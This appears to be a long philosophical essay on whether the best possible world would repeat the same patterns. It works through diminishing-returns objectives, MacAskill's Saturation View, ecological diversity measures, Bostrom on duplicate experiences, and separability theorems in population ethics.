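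10 × 10 + 9 × 9 + 5 × 5 = 206.

If A filled all 206 regions, the world would be worth only 10 × √206, or about 143.5.

No other mixture does better. Adding one more copy of a pattern with quality q and count N increases the total by about q/(2√N), which is 10/20 for A, 9/18 for B and 5/10 for C. These all equal half a point, so the planner gains nothing by replacing a copy of one pattern with a copy of another. Larger changes don't help either, because each further copy added contributes less and each further copy removed loses more. In general, each pattern's share is proportional to the square of its quality.

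If the world is a hundred times larger, with 20,600 regions, the best counts are 10,000, 8,100 and 2,500, in the same proportions as before. Multiplying every count by 100 multiplies every square root by 10, so every mixture becomes ten times as valuable and the ranking stays the same. Economists call preferences with this property homothetic. A household with such preferences buys bread and milk in the same ratio whether rich or poor, as long as prices don't change. The best larger world therefore repeats the smaller one's mixture a hundred times, as tailcalled asserts in the second claim. A commenter on *The saturation view some responses*, a forum copy of MacAskill's follow-up, expects much the same result, with repetition devaluing an experience until different experiences reach an equilibrium with different frequencies.

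The order of the regions doesn't affect the value. There are about 7 × 10⁸⁴ ways to arrange 100 As, 81 Bs and 25 Cs in a row, and each is worth 206. One puts all the As first, so a traveller could cross 100 identical regions before seeing anything new. A preference for variety within blocks would rule that out. If the designer divided 20,600 regions into 100 blocks of 206, applied the formula to each block and added the results, a world with the right mixture in every block would score 20,600. A world with the same counts sorted by pattern would score only about 13,000.

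A planner who controls only a small part of the world may create no variety. Suppose there are already a million regions of each pattern, and she has 100 more to fill. One more A adds 0.005 points, one more B adds 0.0045 and one more C adds 0.0025. Adding 100 copies barely changes these figures, so she should make all 100 regions As. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that a wide range of views that don't simply add up value have the same practical implications as one that does, when the population our choices don't affect is large enough.

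### The same mathematics in reinforcement learning

The occupancy measure is reinforcement learning's counterpart of the pattern counts. It records how often a system takes each action in each state, usually with less weight on later steps. The ordinary objective is linear in the occupancy measure, with the rewards as the weights. Concave utility reinforcement learning replaces this linear function with a concave one, which rises ever more slowly, as the square root does.

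Researchers have practical reasons for doing this. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) gives the example of a system that should explore by maximising the entropy of the states it visits, which is highest when it spends equal time in all of them. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) includes imitation, in which the system is penalised by the squared difference between its own occupancy measure and an expert's. In both examples, the value of visiting a state depends on how often the system goes there. According to *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, the common methods that estimate the value of each state no longer make sense for objectives like these.

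*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) adds that there may be no optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same state. Suppose a robot keeps returning to a junction and should go left half the time. If it can't remember what it did before, it has to choose at random, sampling from a fixed distribution as a language model does with its answers.

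### Stronger and weaker preferences

The square root is only one way to make later copies count for less. The table shows how much of a very large world each pattern would fill under different rules if the patterns' qualities stay the same as before.

| Worth of n copies with quality q | A (quality 10) | B (quality 9) | C (quality 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q × n (the plain sum) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| q × n^0.9 | 74.1% | 25.8% | 0.1% |
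| q × √n | 48.5% | 39.3% | 12.1% |
| q × log(1 + n) | 41.7% | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| q × n/(n + 1) | 37.7% | 35.7% | 26.6% |

If returns diminish only slightly, as with the power of 0.9, nearly three quarters of the world is A and hardly any of it is C. Faster diminishing returns make the shares more equal, but none of these rules adds a fourth pattern.

A badly designed bonus can leave the world almost as uniform as the plain sum does. Suppose the designer keeps the plain sum and adds 20 points for every pattern that occurs at least once. The best world of 206 regions then has 204 As, one B and one C, and is worth 2,114, while 206 As would be worth 2,080. The best world of 20,600 regions still has just one B and one C, and the other 20,598 regions are all A.

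Under the last rule in the table, all the copies of A together are worth less than 10, however many there are, so a world made from the three patterns is worth less than 24. With 206 regions, the best counts are 78, 73 and 55, which give a value of 23.66. A world a hundred times larger reaches 23.997. The best proportions are no longer quite constant. A world of three regions would have one of each pattern, but as the world grows, the proportions approach the shares in the table.

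When returns level off like this, enlarging the world adds almost nothing unless the added regions contain a new pattern. After 78 copies of A, another adds less than 0.002 points, while the first copy of a new pattern adds half a point even if its quality is only 1. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why returns should have a hard ceiling instead of following a logarithm, which also flattens but has no limit. Under a logarithm, a new pattern, if one is available, would still add more than another copy of A. In the best world of 206 regions, the first copy of the new pattern would add 0.69 points and another copy of A about 0.11.

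### More patterns than regions

With three patterns and 206 regions, some pattern must occur at least 69 times, whatever the objective. If there are at least as many patterns as regions, no pattern has to repeat. If it takes 300 bits to describe a region, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. 300 bits is only enough to store about 38 letters of plain text, and describing a region with a person in it would take vastly more.

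Most patterns are worthless, but under the square-root rule a new pattern can be worth using even if it is worse than the best one. A second copy of A adds only 10 × (√2 − 1), or about 4.1 points, so the planner should use every pattern with a quality above 4.1 once before she uses A twice. Suppose a region takes 1,000 bits to describe, and only one pattern in 10¹⁰⁰ is that good. That leaves about 10²⁰¹ patterns, far more than the world has room for, so no two regions of the best world are exactly alike.

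One could still describe such a world as a tiling of samples from a distribution. But with 2 × 10⁹⁰ equally likely patterns, the first repeat should come only after about 2 × 10⁴⁵ random draws. In any world with far fewer regions than that, the second claim is true but harmless, because the samples should all be different. Copies would become unavoidable only if the world kept growing while its regions stayed the same size, since there would eventually be more regions than patterns.

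A preference for variation may be satisfied by trivial differences. If the objective treats two regions as different whenever any detail differs, the planner can take the best region and change the shade of a curtain, then the position of a cup. Each version counts as a new pattern and is almost as good as the original. In his follow-up, MacAskill finds the same weakness in what Nick Bostrom calls Unification, the idea that two exact copies of an experience are one experience. A second copy then adds nothing, but a version in which some background object has a slightly different colour adds nearly as much as the original. The best future would then contain a huge number of almost identical lives, which is not what people who dislike monoculture want. To avoid this, an objective needs a similarity measure, so that near-copies count as repetition.

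### The Saturation View

MacAskill's own proposal, the Saturation View, is an objective with such a measure. It gives value to value-bearers, which can be anything with a level of welfare, such as a life, an experience or a satisfied desire. Every value-bearer has a type, or qualitative kind. An experience's type could include the kind of pleasure (such as awe or cosiness), its complexity, the senses it involves and what it is about. Welfare is not part of the type, so two experiences of the same type can differ in how good they are.

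The types form a landscape. The distance d between two types is smaller the more similar they are, and a measure μ gives the size of each part of the landscape. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each value-bearer sends current to the lamp above its own hue and less current to the lamps nearby. As the current rises, the wheel gets brighter, but each extra unit of current adds less brightness than the one before.

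The appendix to Forethought's draft makes this precise. The current at a type s is called its intensity:

I(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ)).

The sum runs over all value-bearers with positive welfare. Value-bearer i has welfare uᵢ and type tᵢ. Its reach, R, may increase with welfare up to a fixed maximum. The function κ equals 1 at distance zero, never increases with distance, and is 0 at distances of R or more. A value-bearer therefore adds its full welfare at its own type, usually less at neighbouring types, and nothing further away.

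A saturation function φ then turns intensity into illumination. It is 0 when the intensity is 0, it is concave, and it approaches 1 as the intensity grows. Finally, a cap C(s) says how much value a fully lit place in the landscape can contribute. The value of a world without suffering is

V = ∫ C(s) × φ(I(s)) dμ(s).

The integral adds up the illumination over the whole landscape. By default, MacAskill calculates the same integral for negative welfare and subtracts it. The caps add up to a finite total, so no world can be worth more than that.

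This formula still adds up separate scores, but it scores places in the landscape of types rather than regions of the world. Two similar experiences in distant galaxies occupy the same place in that landscape, so the value of one depends on whether the other exists, which makes the objective global.

MacAskill adds two requirements. The first rules out monoculture directly by requiring that any single type leave at least some fixed amount of possible value unrealised. A world with only one type then stays at least that far below the maximum, no matter how many copies it contains. The second, low-welfare confinement, requires that the best world made up only of barely good experiences fall short of what better experiences can achieve. MacAskill needs it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the result that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any number of excellent ones. He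 defends it by arguing that some types, such as creative insight, don't exist in a barely good form. A commenter on Forethought's forum summary calls the requirement an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones. The objection has some force, but the case against monoculture doesn't depend on this requirement.

Two further features are defaults. Under soft saturation, φ is almost a straight line until there are very many similar experiences. One example in the draft is

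φ(x) = x / (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10),

which is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when the illumination is halfway to its limit. A second copy of an experience is then worth almost as much as the first, and small or varied worlds score much as they would under the plain total. Under tiny reach, no value-bearer lights more than a very small fraction τ of the landscape's possible value, so it takes at least 1/τ of them to light everything. MacAskill thinks an outcome close to the maximum would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

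### Nine cells

The draft illustrates the view with a landscape of nine cells in a three-by-three grid, numbered row by row from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right. The eight outer cells represent types of experience with substantial welfare, and cell 5, in the middle, represents experiences with welfare close to zero. An experience of an outer type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A cell with intensity x has illumination x/(x + 1), and the value of a world without suffering is the sum of the illumination of the nine cells.

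Suppose every experience is of type 2, the middle cell of the top row, and their total welfare is 600. Type 2 lights cells 1 to 6, so each of these gets an intensity of 100, and the world is worth 6 × 100/101, or about 5.94. Adding more copies brings the value closer to 6 but never reaches it. A world of one corner type is worth less because that type lights only four cells. But if the same 600 units are spread evenly over all eight outer types, every cell is lit and the world is worth about 8.85. As welfare grows, the value of this varied world approaches 9.

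| Total welfare | All of type 2 | Spread evenly over eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.558 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

Variety raises the value by only about 2 per cent when the world contains little welfare, but by nearly half when total welfare is 600.

However, the toy model needs much less variety than the colour wheel suggests. Type 2 lights the top two rows and type 8 lights the bottom two, so together they light every cell. If each has 300 units of welfare, the world is worth 8.853, slightly more than with eight types. A world that endlessly repeats only two kinds of experience can therefore also approach the maximum of 9.

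MacAskill says the toy model differs from the full theory because each type in the toy model lights so much of the landscape. If each type lit only a tiny area, two types would light almost nothing. But once the world contains a set of types that lights the whole landscape, further copies of that set may do nearly as well as anything new, so the repetition can return on a larger scale. If each of the 20 billion galaxies in Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate had 100 billion stars, with 10 billion people around every star, there would be 2 × 10³¹ people. With a trillion trillion kinds of life, there would be an average of 20 million people of each kind. They wouldn't have to be exact copies, but the view gives almost no reason to avoid copying, which would probably take fewer resources.

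What the Saturation View allows to repeat also depends on what counts as a value-bearer. MacAskill leans towards experiences rather than whole lives. If the value-bearers were whole lives, the view could favour helping people with very unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. But if they are experiences, how they are divided into lives makes no difference. A world in which everyone lives the same long and varied life is then worth as much as one in which people with very different lives have the same experiences between them. So the view doesn't always rank Variety above Homogeneity when the repeated life is rich enough.

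### Order and history

The Saturation View also ignores when and where experiences happen. Forethought's draft presents this as an advantage over some other theories for infinite worlds, which imply that moving planets slightly closer together could make up for adding a great deal of suffering. But some things people value depend on order. Most people would not be indifferent between a century of ruin followed by a century of recovery and the same centuries in reverse order, even though both have the same pattern counts.

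*A formula for fun*, a half-joking attempt to write down one person's preferences about the far future, includes some values of this kind. It rewards a civilisation that keeps expanding its capacity for new kinds of fun, and it penalises any life of sustained decline. A commenter on the post lists others that are hard to fit into any such formula, including life stories that play out over time, the beauty of very large structures in space and time, and the continuing development of people and humanity.

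Shares alone can't describe the best world for someone with such values, because two worlds with the same shares can differ greatly in worth. But these values don't guarantee variety. If the value lies in relations between neighbours, the result about overlapping windows applies, and in a row of cells some periodic arrangement is again among the best. Even a value that depends on the whole world can favour repetition, for example if someone finds a perfect crystal more beautiful than anything else. Relations that span the whole history are harder to satisfy with copies. In a long course of discoveries, for instance, each may depend on all the earlier ones, so repeating an early discovery can't replace making a later one.

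### How far the second claim holds

Tailcalled's second claim holds exactly for the square-root objective with a short list of patterns, where every larger world repeats the same mixture. It holds approximately when returns level off and the world is large, though the planner then gains very little from the extra copies. If the objective rewards variety only inside regions or within separate blocks, there is more repetition than Tailcalled claims, because copies of a single best region or block can fill the world.

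If there are more good patterns than regions, the claim is true only in the sense that someone could produce the best world by sampling, and nothing in that world has to repeat. The claim fails for values that depend on arrangement or history, because no distribution of patterns can describe what makes one world better than another. Many such values still lead to repetition, but for a different reason.

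The Saturation View avoids a world with only one type of experience, but it may or may not avoid endless repetition of a larger set of types. That depends on how many types the landscape has room for compared with how many experiences the world contains. The similarity measure alone determines how many types there is room for.

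## Who decides when two patterns count as different?

Whoever writes the objective decides when two patterns count as different, perhaps without noticing. The square-root rule gives the same credit for a new pattern whether it is a tulip bed with one bulb moved or a bed of cacti. It therefore already contains a similarity measure, which treats any two patterns that differ at all as completely different. A rule that treated all tulip beds as the same would use a different measure. Any preference for variety needs such a measure to determine which differences make a world more varied.

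### One number for variety

Ecologists have long faced this problem when comparing the wildlife of different places. By their most common indices, six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different species. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a family of measures that take similarity into account. The user gives each pair of species i and j a similarity Zᵢⱼ, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If pᵢ is the share of species i in the community, the diversity of order 2 is

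D = 1 / Σ (pᵢ × Zᵢⱼ × pⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each species paired with itself. The sum is the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. The "species" can be any kind of unit, so the formula also works for the patterns in a world.

| Three equally common patterns | Average similarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All wholly unlike | 0.333 | 3 |
| Two are 0.9 similar, the third is unlike both | 0.533 | 1.875 |
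| All are 0.9 similar to each other | 0.933 | 1.07 |

The result is an effective number of patterns, so a score of 1.875 means slightly less variety than two completely different, equally common patterns. A million equally common patterns, each 0.999 similar to all the others, score about 1.001, so a planner would gain almost nothing by making a million near-copies of one pattern.

Other members of the family give more or less weight to rare species, which can affect which of two communities counts as more diverse. However, *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) proves that for any fixed table of similarities (with Zᵢⱼ equal to Zⱼᵢ), one mix is the most diverse under every member of the family. Two designers who want the most diverse mix can therefore disagree about how much weight to give rare patterns and still choose the same world, but they may choose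 different worlds if they disagree about similarity.

The most diverse mix is usually uneven. Leinster and Meckes imagine a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt, where the most diverse mix should be close to a quarter of each frog species and half newts. If the two frog species have a similarity of 0.9 and the newt is completely dissimilar to both, the best shares are about 26 per cent for each frog species and 49 per cent for the newt, which gives a diversity of 2.05.

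Some patterns may drop out completely. Suppose A and B are only 0.2 similar, while C is 0.7 similar to each. An even mix of all three scores 1.45, but an even mix of A and B alone scores 1.67, the maximum, so a planner who wanted only diversity would get rid of C.

The measure also does not depend on size. If half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same. An objective that rewarded only this kind of diversity would score a handful of regions as highly as a full universe, so the designer has to reward quantity separately.

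One way to choose the similarity of two species, from Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), is to decide how many species an even mixture of them should count as. If someone thinks a world of half jazz and half blues contains the equivalent of 1.25 kinds of music, the similarity must be 2/1.25 − 1, or 0.6. Leinster warns that different similarities can lead to opposite verdicts, and that assuming distinct species have nothing in common is as much a choice as any other. A bat and a swallow are far apart genetically but can be close in diet. The same choice arises in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which uses the formula to measure the variety of places in AI-generated images.

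### Four bad rules

The half-joking formula for the far future rewards new kinds of fun and discounts joys that repeat earlier ones. Its LessWrong author tested it by imagining an adversary who couldn't change any of its terms but could choose the rule for when two experiences count as the same. The adversary could ruin the future in at least four ways.

With a coarse rule, a planner runs out of new patterns almost immediately, and the author compares the result to a small, tasteful museum. If the rule has only ten categories of music, the planner might have each kind performed once, magnificently, and leave the rest of the galaxies empty because nothing else would count as new.

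With a fine rule, almost any two experiences count as different, so the discount never applies and the formula becomes a plain sum again. The author expects this to produce the largest possible number of near-identical beings whose lives are barely good. We would expect near-identical lives from the tiling proof. But they need not be barely good, because with limited resources a plain sum is highest when every life is the kind that scores most per unit of resources, and that could be a rich one.

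Leinster and Cobbold suggest turning the distance d between two species into a similarity, exp(−u × d), where the user chooses the constant u. That choice alone can make the rule coarse or fine. Three equally common patterns at a distance of 1 from one another have a diversity of 1.07 if u is 0.1, and 2.96 if u is 5.

An inconsistent rule can keep rewarding the same few experiences. For example, if the rule compares each experience only with the previous one, a breakfast, a swim and a concert repeated in that order will receive the novelty bonus forever, even though every breakfast is the same.

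A badly weighted rule rewards whatever differences take the least energy to make. Suppose a new wallpaper counts for as much as a new language but takes 1 unit of energy instead of 1,000. With a million units, the planner can make a million wallpapers or a thousand languages, so it scores higher by making wallpapers. Penalising energy use, which was meant to prevent waste, strengthens the incentive to make differences that take little energy.

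These are thought experiments, and nobody has to let an adversary control the rule. But a planner who searches hard enough for the highest total would find the same loopholes even without ill will.

The author proposes three fixes. One is to compare each new experience with everything that has already happened, not with single past experiences. Repeating the cycle of breakfast, swim and concert is then no longer rewarded, because all three have happened by the end of the first round.

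Another repair is to admit that the rule for sameness is a value judgement and to be uncertain about it, as with other moral questions. Suppose a "lumper", who sees most joys as variations on a few, gives the museum 10 points and a world of near-copies 1, while a "splitter" does the reverse. If both give a third world 6, that world has the highest average score and by far the highest minimum. The author doesn't know whether the worlds that satisfy both would be rich or cramped. The answer also depends on whose views are counted, since one extreme lumper could make every world look poor.

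The last repair assigns value to the development of a lasting mind rather than to separate experiences. The ten-thousandth child who learns to read then counts in full, while a mind created only to repeat a familiar joy adds almost no value. This fits how people think about children, but it also brings back the original problem. If every childhood counts in full however many others resemble it, the objective is again a sum over persons, and the way to maximize it could again be to repeat the best childhood everywhere.

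The author admits that closing each loophole exposed another in the next term that nobody had defined carefully. That term is now "development", which a clever adversary could fake in throwaway minds. The author recommends writing down three or four concrete ideas of "the same experience" that real moral theories would endorse, rather than adding more terms.

### Is an exact copy worth anything?

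Even perfect similarity doesn't settle whether two experiences count as different, because Unification, the view that exact copies of an experience are one experience, is disputed. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* for the opposite view, Duplication, under which two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences.

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds this implausible. He finds it equally implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an identical brain existed elsewhere.

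The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Chance would then produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere, whatever anyone did. If Unification were true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would exist anyway.

Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin and others, by mistake, as 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because accurate readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But under Unification each possible experience occurs exactly once, so neither reading would be more common and the evidence would be worthless.

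Bostrom grants that a defender of Unification might find other ways to block these conclusions, but he expects those ways to be less natural. The only explicit defence he found was by Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains on an operating table exchanging parts until all their matter had changed places. If one of the brains is yours, you never seem to move, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever of them we call yours.

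Counting experiences is not always simple, even under Duplication. Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and splitting every wire lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation. He argues that one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, not when someone moves the halves apart, because from then on each half could respond independently to different inputs. If the insulation is imperfect, he argues, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. Pattern counts would then no longer be whole numbers.

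Scott Alexander's short story *Answer to Job* (2015), reprinted in the online collection *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*, explores the opposite view. Job asks why God didn't make this universe perfectly happy. God answers that he has already made a perfectly happy universe, and that an identical one would add no people, since two people with identical blissful experiences are one person. Job suggests changing a detail, such as making the sun a cube, but God has already made that universe and every other perfect variation. Once he ran out of perfect universes, he created universes with some evil, then with a great deal, so that everyone whose happiness outweighs their suffering would exist.

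God in the story has unlimited resources, so unlike a planner with a budget, he never has to choose between a cubic sun and something more interesting. Suppose the best life is worth 100, the same life with different curtains 99.9, and a very different life 95, and that each takes the same resources to create. The table shows roughly how much value the next life would add to a world that already contains the best life but nothing like the very different one.

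| Life added | Unification, with a plain sum | Saturation View, few similar lives so far | Saturation View, very many similar lives so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the best life | 0 | almost 100 | almost 0 |
| Best life with new curtains | 99.9 | almost 99.9 | almost 0 |
| Very different life | 95 | almost 95 | almost 95 |

Under Unification, the planner creates the very different life only when the better small variations run out. MacAskill's Saturation View treats an exact copy and a near-copy almost the same way.

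A full explanation of consciousness might settle whether Duplication is true, but it would not settle the dispute between MacAskill's view and the plain total, though one reader of his follow-up suspects it would. MacAskill can already accept that two identical brains have two experiences. He denies only that the trillionth such experience must add as much value as the first, and no fact about brains could decide that.

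### Many kinds of barely good life

A large supply of possible lives creates a different difficulty. The same reader suggests that the number of distinct experiences may be proportional to 2 raised to the number of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so that number would have some 26 billion digits. Even among barely good lives, there could then be far more distinct kinds than anyone could create. The reader imagines 10²⁰ such lives, all different enough from one another, and argues that the Saturation View would rank them above 10 million extremely good ones.

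It probably would. If each barely good life has a welfare of 0.001 and each excellent one 100, the barely good lives total 10¹⁷ and the excellent ones 10⁹. The Saturation View stays close to the plain total when lives are few or varied. But MacAskill claims only that some excellent world is better than every world of barely good lives, however large, and ten million excellent lives would not come close to filling the landscape of types. The example therefore doesn't refute his claim, though it is awkward for anyone who wanted a small number of excellent lives to outweigh a vast number of barely good ones.

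To refute the claim, barely good lives would have to be varied enough to fill as much of the landscape as excellent ones can. The nine-cell model rules this out by design. Its barely good type lights only the middle cell, so a world of barely good experiences can't be worth more than 1, while a world of better ones approaches 9. If the designer added ten more cells, each reachable only by a different barely good type, barely good experiences could light 11 cells and better ones still only 9. The ranking of the two kinds of world would reverse, although the experiences hadn't changed.

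In Forethought's draft, MacAskill argues against adding those cells because types, distances and sizes are themselves value notions, and should capture only "variety worth having". If a huge world of barely good lives seems worse than a smaller, excellent one, its variety isn't worth having. He supports this by asking readers to imagine a future with nothing truly wonderful in it, which he expects them to regard as a terrible loss. He also thinks it is no coincidence that the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the Repugnant Conclusion with lives of Muzak and potatoes, which contain little variety.

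His other reasons rely on an independent idea of similarity. One is that the range of barely positive welfare is tiny compared with the range above it, so barely good experiences may be less varied. This is weak, because welfare is not part of an experience's type. A thousand different mild pleasures could all have a welfare of 0.001. A stronger reason is that some experiences, such as creative insight and perhaps a sense of the sublime, have no barely good form, although a bicycle ride can be worth almost nothing.

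That point works for single experiences but not for whole lives. A life can contain both ecstasy and agony and still be barely worth living overall, so such lives can include the full range of experiences. If the Saturation View counts experiences, it implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which everyone lives one of these "rollercoaster" lives. MacAskill doesn't find this version repugnant.

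### How much the measure has to carry

The appeal to variety worth having is coherent, but it can't help persuade someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, because it relies on a measure designed to fit the judgement that the conclusion is false. MacAskill acknowledges that he treats the landscape by default as a mathematical structure chosen to produce plausible verdicts, and he leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support it.

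With that much freedom, different choices of measure can lead to very different futures. Someone who loved hedonium could assign 99.99 per cent of the landscape's value to slight variations on hedonium, and a world of those variations would then come within 0.01 per cent of the maximum. MacAskill's requirement that a single type always leave some value unrealised doesn't prevent this, because it sets no minimum amount.

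Which kinds of life a good future should contain, and in what proportions, depends very heavily on the measure. But someone still has to specify separately how good each experience is for the person who has it, and improving an experience without changing its type makes a world better under any version of the measure.

A designer can decide case by case which patterns count as different only when the list is short. Comparing every pair among 1,000 patterns takes 499,500 separate judgements of similarity, and a table for all the patterns that 300 bits can describe would not fit in the observable universe. The designer therefore needs a general rule that also covers patterns nobody has considered.

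The studies of repetitive chatbots used such a rule, which gave even answers with different ideas a typical similarity of about 0.7. If we use 0.7 for every pair in Leinster and Cobbold's formula, any number of equally common answers, each with its own idea, counts as fewer than 1.43 kinds of answer. Under an objective that used this rule unchanged, adding a second idea would bring almost no benefit, and adding a third would bring even less.

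## What problems come with a global objective?

An objective that rewards variety across the whole world conflicts with separability, even with an ideal similarity measure. Separability is the principle that whatever two options have in common doesn't affect which is better. Local objectives satisfy it because a region with the same contents in both options adds the same number to both totals.

Suppose life A is slightly better than life B, but someone still prefers a world with one of each to a world with two As. If separability held, we could remove an A from each world and conclude that a lone B is better than a lone A, which contradicts the assumption that A is the better life. So anyone who would give up some welfare for variety has to reject separability. As Forethought's draft explains, variety depends on how a world's inhabitants differ from each other, so nobody can tell what one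 inhabitant adds to it without looking at the rest.

### Five conditions and a sum

Separability is a powerful assumption. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) discusses theories that rank worlds only by people's lifetime welfare, and reports a theorem with five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | If two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for someone and worse for nobody, the first is better. |
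| Continuity | For a fixed population, gradual changes in welfare never make the ranking jump. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which person has which level of welfare. |
| Existence of critical levels | For every world, there is a level of welfare at which one extra person would leave the world exactly as good, if nobody else were affected. |
| Existence independence | People who are equally well off in both worlds don't affect the ranking, and neither does the fact that they exist. |

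Existence independence is separability applied to people. All the theories that meet the five conditions rank worlds by the sum

(g(u₁) − g(c)) + (g(u₂) − g(c)) + …,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the welfare levels of everyone who ever lives, c is a fixed critical level, and g is a continuous function that rises with welfare. If g is a straight line, the result is critical-level utilitarianism, and if c is also zero, it is total utilitarianism. The five conditions also allow a g that flattens out, which gives more weight to gains for the badly off. To exclude that, Blackorby and colleagues need a further condition, that a gain of a given size is equally good whoever receives it.

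One step of the proof shows why the critical level can't vary between worlds. Suppose adding a person with welfare 2 would leave one world exactly as good as before. Everyone else is the same with or without the newcomer, so by existence independence they don't affect the comparison. Adding a person with welfare 2 must then leave every other world exactly as good as before too.

Someone who prefers Variety to Homogeneity already rejects one of the five conditions, since Pareto and Anonymity together favour Homogeneity. But dropping Anonymity while keeping separability wouldn't help her. She could give different kinds of life different scores, for example, but she would still add them up, and copies of the highest-scoring kind would fill her best world.

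Sums also have awkward consequences. If the critical level is zero and g is a straight line, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. If the critical level is 30, one person with welfare −30 counts for −60, while four people with decent lives at 10 count for −80, so the world with the miserable person is better. Blackorby and colleagues accept results like this to keep existence independence. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) derives a sum without starting from separability. It uses weak principles about gambles, and applies the one about individuals only to people who are certain to exist. Anyone who rejects the sum must also reject at least one of the paper's assumptions.

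### Euclid and the ancient Egyptians

The standard objection to theories without separability is that they make remote lives relevant to present choices. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate it with a parent who can spend some resources on improving their disabled child's life or on having a second child. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

| Choice | Parent | First child | Second child | Average if Euclid's welfare was 4 | Average if it was −10 |
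|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the first child | 6 | 5 | none | 5 | 1/3 |
| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1/2 |

According to average utilitarianism, the parent should help the first child if Euclid had a good life and have a second child if he had a terrible one. Total utilitarianism favours having the second child by one point however Euclid's life went, though many people dislike that answer too.

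A preference for variety raises the same problem. Suppose we can found a society of river farmers or a society of deep-sea divers. If ancient Egypt already had many river farmers, that favours the divers, and so would a planet of river farmers in another galaxy. To choose, we would need to know what kinds of lives other people have had, as well as how good those lives were. Blackorby and colleagues imagine colonists on a distant planet who have permanently lost contact with Earth. Without existence independence, the colonists may be unable to rank their own options, because the ranking depends on people they can learn nothing about.

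Ignoring only the utilities of the dead would not leave much room for variety either. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) starts from the axiom of independence of the utilities of the dead and still arrives at critical-level principles.

### Nearly a sum in ordinary cases

MacAskill replies that his Saturation View departs from separability only where the departure seems reasonable. A population's footprint, in his terms, is the part of the landscape of types that it covers. If two populations' footprints don't overlap, their combined value is exactly the sum of their separate values. Aliens whose experiences are nothing like ours therefore have no bearing on our choices.

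The nine-cell model can't illustrate this, because every type lights the middle cell and all footprints therefore overlap. In a landscape of a trillion trillion cells where each type lights only one, two populations, each with 10 billion randomly chosen types, would share a type about once in 10,000 cases. But human lives aren't a random sample of everything possible. Future humans would probably have many experiences that the ancient Egyptians also had, such as grief, toothache and the pleasure of cold beer.

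MacAskill handles overlapping footprints with soft saturation, which keeps returns almost constant at first. The table shows how returns fall along his example curve, x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10). Here x is the welfare already present at one place in the landscape, scaled so that x = 1 would light that place fully if returns never diminished.

| Welfare already present (x) | Worth of a little more, compared with the first |
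|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 89% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.05% |

Forethought's draft suggests that it might take around 10³⁶ replicas to get halfway to the limit. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Even with the simpler curve x/(x + 1), and even if all those people had been copies of one another, they would lower the worth of one more copy by only about two parts in 10²⁵. Egyptology could then affect a choice only if the options were otherwise almost exactly tied. MacAskill compares the plain total to Newtonian mechanics, which is nearly right except in extreme conditions.

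He also questions whether the dependence is strange even when it is large. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society already existed, it would seem natural to take that into account before making another. More speculatively, he suggests that if psychological similarity is what matters in survival, very similar lives may in some sense be parts of one life, and few people insist on separability within a life.

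The reply works as long as there are far fewer similar lives than the number at which the designer's curve bends. It fails in the enormous futures that the preference for variety was meant to influence. It may also fail today, if the universe contains enough lives like ours beyond what we can see.

### Cheap suffering

The same flattening has much worse implications for suffering. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, then in a world with twice the saturating amount of some torment, additional torment counts only about a two-thousandth as much as the first victim's, and it counts even less in a world with more suffering. MacAskill concedes that for any amount of suffering, there are situations in which his view ranks adding all of it, along with one barely good life, above doing nothing. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the difficulties with very bad worlds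 the strongest argument against his view.

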